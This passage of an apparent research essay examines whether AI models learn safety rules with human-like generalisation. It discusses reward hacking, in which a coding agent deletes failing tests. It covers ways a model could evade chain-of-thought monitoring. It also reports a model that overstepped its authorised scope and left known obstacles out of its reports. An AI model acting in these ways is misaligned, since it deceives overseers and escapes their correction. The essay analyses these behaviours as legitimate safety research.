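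Some failures may come from the test itself. In another trial from the same collection, a man says that his new laptop cost $51, and the model has to judge how likely each of ten prices is. In half its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 gave every price the same probability. That looks more like trouble with the answer format than an unusual belief about laptop prices.

Most of these tests also put the examples in a prompt, while developers usually teach safety rules by fine-tuning. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on 18 open models, using strings of symbols from artificial grammars. Both methods led a model to favour similar strings when it had only partly learned a grammar, but the strings became less similar as it learned the grammar better. A model that plays the number game strangely might therefore still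 learn a sensible rule when fine-tuned on thousands of refusals, and the reverse is also possible.

A human-like prior can also be one influence among several. The student model that picked up a preference for cats still has the ordinary concept of a cat and answers in ordinary English, so training on the numbers changed its preferences without replacing its concepts. Most of the evidence concerns numbers, grammar and favourite animals. It would count more heavily against (b) if it showed models departing from people on consent, deception and harm. Moral judgement was one of the main topics in Wu and colleagues' collection, but Gemini matched people least on physical reasoning.

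### How much difference safety can tolerate

Carlsmith argued in November 2025 that a safe AI system has to extend its rules well enough on dangerous inputs, meaning those that give it a real chance to do serious harm, but doesn't have to match people everywhere. On this view, a model can differ from people on whether 41 belongs with 15, 39 and 35, as long as it reliably refuses to help a poisoner or to escape its developers' control.

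The kernel formula shows why this is possible. The first learner in the earlier example gave the sale of a car with faulty brakes a score of −0.7. Another learner with a noticeably different sense of similarity might give it −0.2, but both would disapprove of the sale. Learners with many different concepts of harm can agree about clear cases, and some of the most dangerous actions, such as secretly disabling the monitoring that developers rely on, may be clear cases.

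Carlsmith concedes that alien motives are harder to predict. People know a good deal about how other people respond to temptation, pressure and flattery. Developers can use some of that knowledge to guess how a system with human-like motives will act in situations they haven't tested, but if its motives are alien, they have to rely much more on tests.

This makes extreme and novel cases the most serious problem for his argument. A very capable system may have options that no person has had, and that neither its training examples nor human writing describes. Two concepts of harm could classify every request a chatbot has received the same way but classify those options differently, much as "green" and "grue" do with emeralds. The danger is greater if the system searches for plans that its own concept of "harmless" rates highly, because the search may find plans that the concept rates wrongly.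 The altered pictures show how easily a deliberate search can find such errors in an image network.

How serious this is depends partly on the system's job. A model that only has to refuse a few clearly forbidden kinds of action needs a less exact concept than one that has to find the best plan for a whole society. But the results with "blorked" suggest that models may be least like people when no familiar case offers a close analogy, and the most dangerous options may well be unfamiliar in this way. Comparisons between people and models would be more useful for safety if they focused on unfamiliar harms, such as new kinds of fraud or ways of evading oversight that nobody has yet written about.

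## Whether reward training and synthetic data weaken the human bias

Reward training scores what a model writes instead of giving it sample answers to imitate, so it can favour outputs that no person would have thought of. Developers also train models on text written by other models, which comes from people only indirectly. Either practice could weaken the human bias that, according to claim (b), models acquire in pretraining.

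### When a higher score beats the familiar reading

Suppose a user asks a coding model to make a program pass its tests. Nearly everyone would take this as a request to fix the program. An odd reading would allow any method, including deleting the tests that fail. The scoring software gives one point if the remaining tests pass and none otherwise. If the model can't fix the bug, it earns the point by following the odd reading but not by following the ordinary one.

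Developers can add a penalty that discourages the model from moving far from where it started. Training then looks for the new probabilities that maximise

average reward − β · Σ p_new log(p_new / p_old)

The sum measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. At the best trade-off, reward − β log(p_new / p_old) has to be the same for every reading, because otherwise shifting a little probability from one reading to another would improve the total. Rearranging gives

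p_new ∝ p_old × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the ordinary reading starts with a probability of 0.99 and the odd one with 0.01. The extra point multiplies the odds of the odd reading by e, or about 2.7, at β = 1, and by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, at β = 0.1. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a reading that starts with a probability of one in a million.

| β | Odd reading starts at 1 in 100 | Odd reading starts at 1 in 1,000,000 |
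|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(reward/β) in place of the likelihood. If two readings earn the same reward, their odds don't change, as with the ambiguous examples earlier. So reward training overrides a human bias only where another reading earns a higher reward. It can also strengthen that bias. If a reviewer catches the deleted tests and takes a point off instead of adding one, at β = 0.1 the probability of the odd reading falls from one in a hundred to less than one in two million.

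### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes where training would end if it reached the ideal trade-off, and real training may stop well short. Training can only reward things the model does. If the odd reading has a probability of 1%, it will probably turn up within 100 attempts. If the probability is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that it won't turn up in 10,000 attempts, in which case training can't reward it. The bias from pretraining may therefore protect the ordinary reading better than the table suggests.

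A less reassuring omission is that the formula treats each request separately, while a real network uses the same weights for all of them. The formula therefore cannot predict whether a model that learns to delete failing tests will also start hiding failed payments in a company's accounts. The penalty also ties the model to its starting point, which is usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned. If fine-tuning selected the wrong rule, the penalty helps to preserve it.

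The formula describes what a model does but not how it represents concepts, which is the most important omission for the thesis. When the odd reading rises from 1% to 99.6%, the model may still represent the ordinary reading as clearly as before. Similarly, a student who learns that an examiner marks by length will write longer essays without forgetting what a good essay is. To find out whether reward training changes a model's concepts or only how it uses them, researchers have to look inside the model.

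### What carries over inside the model

Evidence from inside models mostly suggests that concepts learned in pretraining survive later training. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training, which covers both fine-tuning and reward training, largely reuses features from pretraining. They note that feature-finding tools still work after post-training, and they cite Chen and colleagues, who found patterns of activity for traits such as "evil" and a readiness to flatter. The pattern for "evil" breaks down into smaller features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which also respond to pretraining text on those subjects. The patterns change in similar ways whether a prompt or training brings out the trait.

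Marks and colleagues explain the reuse by comparing it to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into different limbs instead of producing a new set each time. Adapting what a network already has should likewise be easier during training than building a replacement.

Their evidence may overrepresent features that a network keeps from pretraining, because these may be easier for researchers to understand than features it builds later. Carlsmith raises a similar concern about selection. The evidence also doesn't separate reward training from ordinary fine-tuning, and most of the comparisons date from 2024, although one involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more recent model.

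Even a complete list of the features that survive reward training wouldn't show how a model extends a rule to new cases. Suppose one feature indicates whether the user gave permission and another whether the task is finished. Reward training could leave both intact but make the second count ten times as much. The model would still encode permission in a human way, but it would decide borderline cases very differently from a person. The studies of concept geometry have the same limit, and they mostly compare models that differ in too many ways to show what reward training contributed. Comparing the similarities among one model's concepts just before and just after reward training would be much more informative, especially for requests about permission and harm.

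It is also unclear how much a model can learn after pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues, who found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, which suggests that later training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. But Marks and colleagues also cite Donoway and colleagues, whose small pretrained models apparently learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Training that can create a new skill could presumably also create a new way of grouping cases.

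Marks and colleagues expect post-training to grow, which they think will probably make models less like their pretrained versions. Tasks with no human counterpart, such as interpreting genetic data or running machinery in hundreds of factories at once, could have a stronger effect because no character in human text does anything similar. They add that their account didn't seem to become a worse guide to how assistants behave in 2025, even though developers scaled up post-training substantially that year. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but they work closely with such models.

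They also describe how reward training could make a model behave in an inhuman way even if every character it plays is recognisably human. If a company rewards a model for keeping users engaged, the model might learn to switch between characters until it finds one that holds a particular user's attention. The model as a whole would then pursue the user's attention even if none of the characters wanted it.

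Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. In Carlsmith's summary, they think current methods produce a mix of strange drives that happened to earn reward during training, and they often compare this process to natural selection. Carlsmith responds that natural selection couldn't make people want to spread their genes as such, because nobody had a concept of genetic fitness until quite recently. A language model probably has a concept of honesty before reward training begins, so the training can directly give it a motive to be honest.

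He also notes that the bad behaviour researchers had seen by November 2025, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown, mostly served goals that people can recognise, often just completing the task. Some cases might instead reflect a drive for power or survival, but he knew of no especially worrying case in which a model went rogue for a truly strange goal. The coding example fits this pattern, because the purpose of deleting the tests is easy to understand even though the reading of the request is odd.

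### When the reasoning stops looking like English

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, the reasoning doesn't have to be readable, and even a small advantage could change its wording. Suppose an odd abbreviation saves enough space for an extra check, which raises the reward by a tenth of a point. At β = 0.01, that has the same effect as a whole point at β = 0.1, and a model that used the abbreviation 1% of the time would come to use it almost always.

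The extreme case is "neuralese", a private language that helps a model solve problems but that people can't follow. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether to expect it. The text should stay readable if the model treats its reasoning as the assistant character's thoughts, because characters in human writing think in ordinary language. There is less to keep the reasoning in English if the model treats it as scratch work.

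Carlsmith read the reasoning that models produced when OpenAI and Apollo Research tested them for signs of secretly pursuing their own aims, and it gave him the impression of a "strange, alien mind". He calls the interpretation an open question. One reader's reaction to a set of transcripts can't show how far the language has moved from English or whether reward training moved it. Researchers could measure this better by counting how often unusual words and constructions appear at successive stages of training, and by testing whether other readers can still predict the model's answer from its reasoning.

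Strange wording is weak evidence of strange concepts. Doctors write "SOB" in patients' notes to mean "short of breath", and the abbreviation misleads outsiders even though the concept is ordinary. A model could similarly adopt an odd word for permission but apply the concept as people do.

A model can also write clear English that gives little sign of what it is doing. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, November 2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. This monitoring checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. A model could evade it by using private shorthand, leaving things out or writing something that sounds innocent. Only the shorthand would be drift away from English, and writing something that sounds innocent might even depend on a good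 grasp of what people find suspicious.

### Learning from text that models wrote

Synthetic data is text that a model produces for training. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, used refusals that GPT-3.5 wrote. The success of those refusals suggests that machine-written text can preserve at least some human distinctions.

Synthetic data can lose distinctions that matter only rarely. Suppose one human-written text in a thousand depends on the difference between agreeing freely and agreeing under pressure. A model that has learned to produce such texts at exactly that rate still has a 37% chance of producing none when it writes 1,000 new texts. A second model trained only on those texts may then have no examples of the distinction to learn from.

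Small losses can also accumulate if developers replace human text with model output instead of adding to it. In a hypothetical case where each generation of models writes about the distinction half as often as the text it learned from, the rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 32,000 after five generations. If half of every new collection is human writing, the rate never falls below two-thirds of its original level.

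Models may also narrow the range of human judgement. When Wu and colleagues ran leading models repeatedly, the models' answers varied less than people's. If a developer used such answers as training labels, a question that divides people could look settled.

The settled answer might also be one that most people reject. In the number-game trial where three of those models always accepted 41, only two of 11 people did. At those rates, all of a hundred labels from the models would be "yes", compared with about 18 of a hundred from people. A new model trained on the machine labels would learn the minority view as if it were unanimous. Moral judgements may not shift as much, but the same thing could happen with whether a misleading true statement counts as a lie, and a reviewer who saw only the labels would have no reason to suspect it. Other distortions don't show in the text at all, such as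 the liking for cats passed on through the number lists.

Pretraining data can also include machine-written text that nobody deliberately selected. Marks and colleagues suggest that descriptions and transcripts of earlier chatbots gradually build a shared idea of what an AI assistant is like, which later assistants draw on. They think that if developers did not shape a model's emotional expressions, it would probably imitate those of people and earlier assistants in its pretraining text. Later models could therefore learn habits from earlier models as well as from human writers.

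Synthetic data complicates the thesis because it makes the boundary of "human text" unclear. If a model trained entirely on another model's writing learned safety rules well, that wouldn't refute claim (c), because the model that produced the data got its distinctions from people and could have passed them on. To test (c), researchers need data without human writing anywhere in its history.

### A model that overstepped its permission

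On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to meet the company's standards in internal tests (Sriram, Basil and Bueno Rebolledo, *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, Reuters). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe (cited in an earlier Reuters story, which CNA published as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

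The Reuters report doesn't show whether the model misread the limits or disregarded them. For example, if a model asked to tidy a folder of photographs also deletes the backup copies, it may have taken "tidy" to include the backups, or it may have represented them as off limits and deleted them anyway to finish the job.

These two failures have different implications for the thesis. If the model misread the limit, it generalised "permitted" differently from the way people would, which counts against claim (b), at least for this model after all its training. If it disregarded the limit, its concept of permission could still be entirely human, since people also knowingly overstep their permission, and the fault would lie in its disposition to act on the concept. Clearer or more varied examples of what a user has allowed might correct a misreading, but a model that already recognises the limit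 needs a stronger reason to respect it.

The inaccurate reports don't show whether a model disregarded a limit or failed to notice that it applied. A model that hides an action may well have represented it as forbidden, but a model could also give a false account because it lost track of a long task. Asking the model afterwards whether it had permission wouldn't be enough, since its answer might not reflect what guided the action. Researchers could learn more by repeating the task and restating the limit just before the decisive step. If the model stopped overstepping, it had probably failed to notice that the limit applied, whereas if it continued, it more likely disregarded the limit.

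The published accounts also don't establish that reward training was responsible. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, and Jain said it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The reward formula suggests one way reward training could lead an agent to overstep. If scoring penalises unfinished work more reliably than unauthorised work, training will favour overstepping even in a model that recognises every limit. But faulty examples or some other change to the model could have had the same effect.

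According to the passages thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. If the model had detected those obstacles, the omission looks more like a fault of disposition than of understanding.

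## Learners with other architectures or without human data

Almost every model discussed so far is a transformer trained on human text, so when one generalizes sensibly from an example, either the text or the architecture could be the cause. To separate the two effects, researchers need learners that are not transformers, were not trained on human text, or both.

| | Learned from human text | Learned without human data |
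|---|---|---|
| **Transformer** | Qwen3-8B, Pythia | Transformers trained on brackets or other artificial strings |
| **Other architecture** | Mamba, or an older network trained on web pages | AlphaZero, or an agent that learns a video game by trial and error |

### Four examples and three kinds of network

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, tested how much architecture matters when a learner has almost nothing else to guide it. They trained convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers from scratch on artificial strings. A convolutional network combines neighbouring symbols through a small sliding window. An LSTM reads symbols one at a time and updates a memory. A transformer processes each symbol using information from all the others.

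In one task, Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained each kind of network 100 times, from different random starting points, on only four examples. The correct output was "b" for "aaaabaaaa", "a" for "bbbbabbbb", "a" for nine a's and "b" for nine b's. These examples fit both the rule "give the middle symbol", which treats the string as a nested structure, and the rule "give the fifth symbol", which only counts from the left. The two rules give different outputs for "aabaa", where the middle symbol is "b" and the fifth is "a".

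| Network | Runs that always gave the middle symbol | Runs that always gave the fifth symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0% | 100% |
| Transformer | 69% | 0% |
| LSTM that can look back at the input | 30% | 0% |
| LSTM that can't | 5% | 0% |

Many runs followed neither rule perfectly, so the researchers added a finer measure. They revealed the answers under one rule a few at a time, retrained the network after each batch, and added up −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to each correct answer before seeing it. A lower total means the network learns the rule more easily. For the LSTM that can't look back, the total was 31 for the middle-symbol rule and 62 for the fifth-symbol rule, so it favored the middle-symbol rule, as the transformer did, even though it rarely got every answer right.

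Architecture alone, without any human text, can therefore produce the preference for nested structure that linguists have attributed to children. But the same networks behaved less like people on another task. After training on one example, in which 40 a's became 40 b's, nearly every LSTM produced as many b's as a's, while more than 90% of the transformers and convolutional networks produced 40 b's whatever the input. Most people would presumably count, so no single architecture was the most human-like on every task.

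These preferences also depend on more than the architecture. Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested 136 variations in network size and other settings and saw only three reversals. Yet McCoy and colleagues had found that LSTMs preferred linear rules. Kharitonov and Chaabouni think the difference comes from their much heavier use of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), every LSTM leaned towards a nested rule, while the rule that transformers favored varied from run to run. About a quarter of the transformers perfectly learned a rule that only compares counts.

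Architectures rank differently again on learning from examples in a prompt. *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance* (2025) trained networks to work out rules from examples in artificial problems. Transformers and Mamba, a newer design, could handle sets of candidate rules they hadn't been trained on, but LSTMs couldn't.

### Different networks that read the same text

Architecture might matter less when a model has billions of words to learn from. Mamba allows a good test of this because it is a state-space model, which carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier word. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared Mamba with Pythia, a transformer of the same size. Both models had learned from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

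The two models represent text very differently overall. Most of the variation in Pythia's internal activity lies along one direction, while Mamba's is spread over many. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz took 10,000 words and word fragments and found the ten nearest neighbours of each in both models. Layers at similar depths shared many of these neighbours, and Pythia reached this high overlap after only about 4% of its training. The models' representations of a single type of fact, such as people's occupations, also matched much better than their representations of text in general.

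Labels spread mostly to similar cases, so two learners with the same neighbourhoods of similar cases would often extend an example in similar ways, even if their overall arrangements differ. But Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's evidence is correlational and doesn't show that either model relies on these neighbourhoods when it generates text.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) makes a stronger claim. It reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features align closely with features in Pythia, and concludes that the structure of language matters far more than the architecture. The figure depends on how strict a match has to be, and with so many features to choose from, a fairly good match may be weak evidence of similarity. The differences it found were in structure and syntax, as they were in the small networks.

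*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) found a more limited match among five language models, one of them a state-space model. After rotating the models' final-layer representations into a common space, the researchers could match a representation in one model to its counterpart in another 91% to 93% of the time. The method failed for mathematical and logical notation, and in the middle layers. The failure in the middle layers weakens the case for a shared human-like geometry, because that is where Singh and Chopra found the most human-like arrangement of colours and musical notes. The models may agree in the final layer partly because that layer has the same task in all of them, which is to produce the next word.

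In the best-controlled comparison, networks with different architectures learned partly different representations from the same text. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained networks with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion words and word fragments, then examined how they represented the numbers from 0 to 999. Every network's representations had patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They then tested whether a simple classifier could identify a number's last digit from its representation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network, scored 78. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, scored at chance, although its ten-number pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

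A network can have the pattern without a usable feature because the pattern depends on averages. Suppose the network places numbers on an internal scale, where those ending in 3 have an average position of 3 and those ending in 4 have an average position of 4. The two groups are easy to tell apart if individual positions differ from their group's average by 0.1. If they differ by 50, the groups overlap almost completely, even though their averages are still 1 apart. The LSTM performed above chance only when Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry information past a layer.

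The transformer also fell to chance when Fu and colleagues replaced each number in the text with a random one, keeping only how common each number was. A usable feature therefore needed both informative text and a suitable network. The same could be true of consent. Two networks might both represent whether a person agreed to something, but only one clearly enough for fine-tuning to use.

Diffusion language models also learn from text, but they are trained to restore missing words throughout a passage instead of predicting one word after another. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, found that the early layers of one such model, LLaDA, changed its representations very little. LLaDA kept 94% of its score on school mathematics when they skipped six layers, while Qwen2.5, which predicts one word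 after another, kept only 42% when they skipped four. A third model, Dream, was Qwen2.5 with further diffusion training, and its layers still worked much like Qwen2.5's. This is some evidence that early training has lasting effects even when the task changes, although LLaDA and Qwen2.5 had learned from different texts.

Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained an autoregressive model and a masked diffusion model on the same small collection of simple stories. The autoregressive model began 99.8% of its stories with the same word, while 93.4% of the diffusion model's stories had a unique five-word opening. This is a large difference in how the models write, but it doesn't show whether they have different concepts.

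The thesis is about which rule a model learns from ambiguous examples, and none of these comparisons tested that. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, because Mamba and Pythia are both public. Researchers could fine-tune them on Warstadt and colleagues' ambiguous sentences, or on refusals that fit two rules, and see whether both models learn the same rule.

### Chess concepts without human games

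DeepMind's AlphaZero differs from language models in both architecture and training data. It combines a convolutional network with a search through possible moves, and it learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) chose to study it because it had not learned from human games. They suspected that other networks might contain recognisable concepts only because they had learned from human data.

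McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games, which AlphaZero had never trained on, and calculated the value of many human concepts in each position. Some were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as king safety and mobility, came from the scoring rules of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. For each concept, they looked for a weighted sum of AlphaZero's internal activity that would predict the concept's value in new positions.

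McGrath and colleagues could predict many of the concepts well, and often better from the network's internal activity than from the board, so the network had computed something relevant. The concepts also developed in much the same way in a second training run. Early in training, AlphaZero's assessment of a position depended mostly on which pieces each side had, while king safety and mobility became important later. But the predictions were usually incomplete, and the researchers stress that the results show only a correlation, so AlphaZero may not use a concept in the form that people do.

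These results count against claim (c) as a general claim about concepts, because they show that human-like concepts can come from sources other than human data. But AlphaZero had the same rules and the same goal as human players. An attack on two pieces at once is useful to anyone who wants to win at chess, so any strong player has a reason to notice it. A learner whose goals differ from people's has no such reason to notice whether somebody gave permission.

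Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They started with positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then searched for directions in the network's activity that separated AlphaZero's preferred line of play from weaker alternatives. They kept a direction only if examples of it helped another network choose AlphaZero's moves, and if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than patterns from human games did.

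Four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each grandmaster had only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so the percentages represent about 13 correct answers out of 52 before study and 24 out of 52 afterwards. There was no comparison group, and the new puzzles may have been easier. It is encouraging that people could apparently learn something from a system trained without human data, using four examples per concept, but four of the world's best players still missed more than half of the new puzzles. If such a system learned a safety rule from human examples with the same success, it would apply the rule far too unreliably.

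Many of AlphaZero's new concepts combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. In one line, White moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance, which later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero has no such habits. Two learners can therefore share many concepts and still notice different ones in the same position. Some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, so they knew of the move but weren't disposed to play it.

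### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of a learner learning the wrong goal comes from the 2022 paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent started at the left and received a reward when it reached a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still jump over gaps and avoid monsters, so it had kept its skills but was using them for the wrong goal.

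The agent had learned only from the game, with no human text or demonstrations, but it is not good evidence for (d) because both "reach the coin" and "go right" fitted every training level. Under the odds formula given earlier, thousands more levels of the same kind would not have helped to decide between them.

A person who had seen only those episodes couldn't have been sure of the intended rule either. Coins in video games are usually worth collecting, which favours that rule. But in many platform games the aim is to reach the right-hand end of the level, so someone who knew them might well have guessed "go right".

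A person would probably have handled the uncertainty better, though. Most players who saw the coin halfway along would pick it up and then carry on to the end, because this satisfies both rules with little extra effort. The agent's training gave it no reason to allow for a second possible goal. For safety, being willing to satisfy several readings of an instruction may be as valuable as guessing the right one.

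Much of a person's advantage would come from knowing what coins are. Researchers could measure how much by replacing the coin with a plain grey block and asking people who had watched the training levels what earned the reward. If most people said "reaching the end", the agent's mistake would be weak evidence that it learns differently from people. Better examples also helped, as in López-Ávila and colleagues' work. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often.

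### Concepts that the world itself might teach

The main rival to claim (c) is that some concepts are useful to any learner because of how the world works. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. It starts from the idea that most details of a thing don't affect what happens far away from it. A balloon contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone across the room can predict whether it will burst from only a few numbers, such as the pressure inside and the strength of the rubber.

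In symbols, let X be everything about the balloon and Y be whatever happens at a distance. A summary f(X) loses nothing that matters if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

The hypothesis is that such summaries are usually small, that many kinds of learners will discover roughly the same ones, and that they match concepts people already use. If so, a learner whose architecture and data were both very different from a human's could still have a concept of pressure or of a tree, and a few examples might be enough to show which concept someone meant.

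The hypothesis works best for physical kinds. Dogs differ from cats in their skeletons, sounds, smells and behaviour, and these differences occur together. A learner that studied only skeletons would therefore divide the animals the same way as one that studied only sounds. AlphaZero's concepts also fit the hypothesis, because the rules of chess make some features of a position matter many moves later.

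Permission is different because it may leave almost no physical trace. A man who drives away in his neighbour's car is stealing it unless she told him the day before that he could take it. The drive is physically the same either way. The difference shows up only in what people do later, so a learner that never has to predict people gains little by forming the concept.

This suggests that a learner might not need human *text* to learn the concept of permission. Years of video of people lending, borrowing and stealing might be enough. That would refute (c) as worded but leave its main idea mostly intact, because such video is still human data.

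Honesty is a harder case. Any creatures that exchange signals have a reason to track whose signals are reliable, so a rough concept of honesty might arise naturally wherever there is communication. The human concept has finer boundaries, such as whether a polite compliment counts as dishonest, and these often depend on custom. It is hard to see how a learner without human data could work out where those boundaries are.

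Even if every learner discovers a certain concept, a learner trained on examples might end up applying a different one. For example, a learner with a natural concept of deception could still learn to apply "deception that a rater would notice" if that fits the raters' marks better. The natural abstraction hypothesis explains why a learner might have the right concept available, but not why training would lead the learner to use it.

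To separate these possibilities, researchers could build a simulated world without human data, where creatures store food and can signal that others may take it. They would train a learner to predict or live in this world, then teach it a rule from examples in which every forbidden act is unpermitted and fast, and every allowed act is permitted and slow. If the learner then forbade slow theft and allowed fast borrowing, social life in general would be enough to favour the concept of permission. That would be stronger evidence against (c) than any result from chess.

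### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from "brain-like" AI, which would learn by reinforcement and use human text only as information. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance instead think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence.

Byrnes's argument in *Foom & Doom 2* depends on a claimed difference in how language models and brains turn learning into behaviour. When a language model learns that people usually respond to a certain question with a certain answer, it becomes likely to give that answer itself, because its predictions are also its outputs. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". He thinks that brains don't work this way. One person may know exactly what another would say without feeling any urge to say it. People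 do copy one another, but he thinks they do so because they want to, for example because they admire the person they are copying.

In the reward formula given earlier, a language model's starting probabilities come largely from imitating people, so the model starts out much more likely to act on the ordinary human reading of a request than on an odd one. A brain-like learner might know just as well which reading is ordinary, but this knowledge wouldn't make it more likely to act on that reading at the start.

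One reply is that this argument gives more reason to doubt a learner's disposition than its ability to notice the right feature. A brain-like learner that read human text could still pick up distinctions such as whether someone consented, and use them when it later learned from labelled examples. Mamba gives this reply some support, because it is a quite different network but ends up with similar neighbourhoods after reading the same text. But Mamba also learns by imitation, so it can't show what a learner would do if it used text only as information. Byrnes's concern also remains if the system is rewarded for its actions instead of learning from labelled cases.

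Children raise a problem for (c) itself, because they learn many rules from a few scoldings before they can read. If Byrnes is right about brains, they also learn without this kind of imitation. So human text can't be the only thing that closes the gap. Byrnes attributes much of human kindness to innate social drives, which evolution supplied. Children are therefore a counterexample to the claim about text, but not to the broader idea that a learner needs some human source for its biases. A developer who wanted a brain-like AI to learn as a child does might have to build in similar drives.

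### Which combinations have evidence

The evidence is very uneven across the four combinations in the table. Researchers have directly tested safety rules only on language models that learned from human text, almost all of them transformers. Those tests can show whether (b) is true, but not whether other kinds of learners could learn safety rules from examples.

There is good evidence that other architectures trained on human text form similar neighbourhoods, and some evidence, from the numbers experiment, that architecture still determines which features become usable. A new kind of network trained on human text could therefore plausibly generalise from many safety examples much as a transformer does, though none of the studies described here tested this.

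The evidence on transformers trained without human data comes from artificial tasks, such as those with brackets, that involve nothing like harm or consent. The most striking results come from learners that were not transformers and had no human data, and these results are mixed. AlphaZero developed many human chess concepts, while the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from examples that might have misled a person too. Claim (c) is therefore false for chess and some simple structural rules, and untested for the social concepts that most safety rules depend on.

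## Whether human biases can be taught on purpose

If developers could give a learner a human bias directly, they could then teach it safety rules from examples without relying on pretraining on a very large body of text. Researchers have tried to teach human biases using written descriptions, artificial practice tasks and similarity judgments. None of these studies taught a safety rule, but their results show how much human input is needed to teach a bias and how far the bias carries over to new tasks.

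### Learning from descriptions

In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (2022), Kumar and colleagues first tested which patterns people expect. They showed people a grid of 16 red and white tiles with one tile covered, and asked what colour that tile should be if a very simple rule had produced the board. The next person saw the board with that answer filled in and a different tile covered. The boards that came up most often were the ones people found most natural.

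Kumar and colleagues also trained a small network that predicted covered tiles on these boards with over 99% accuracy, and they used it to produce new boards in the same way. The machine-made boards had similar statistics, including about the same number of red tiles, but they reflected the network's predictions rather than people's expectations.

Players uncovered tiles on the boards, trying to find every red tile while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human boards, but an agent trained only on those boards did better on the machine-made ones, so learning from data that people produced doesn't guarantee a human bias.

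The researchers then gave the agents a second task, which was to predict a description of the hidden board while playing. People had written 9 to 12 descriptions of each of 500 boards, and a version of RoBERTa turned each description into a list of 768 numbers for the agent to predict. Other agents had to predict something else about the board.

| What the agent predicted while playing | Boards on which it did better |
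|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Machine-made |
| A list of the row and column of each red tile | Machine-made |
| The board itself | No significant difference |
| People's descriptions | Human |
| Programs that draw the board from basic commands | No significant difference |
| Programs that can also use saved combinations of commands | Human |

A person might write "a U shape" where the list gives seven locations. To predict "a U shape", an agent has to work out the shape after uncovering a few tiles, and the shape indicates where the remaining red tiles are. Predicting the human descriptions also made the agent worse at the machine-made boards than it had been with no second task.

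Five thousand or so short descriptions are a tiny amount of text by the standards of pretraining, so the result supports the thesis's emphasis on human data but weakens its link to pretraining on a huge scale. However, RoBERTa, which encoded the descriptions, had itself learned from billions of words. RoBERTa can't be the whole explanation, because it also encoded the lists of locations, and those didn't produce a human bias. But the descriptions might not have worked without it.

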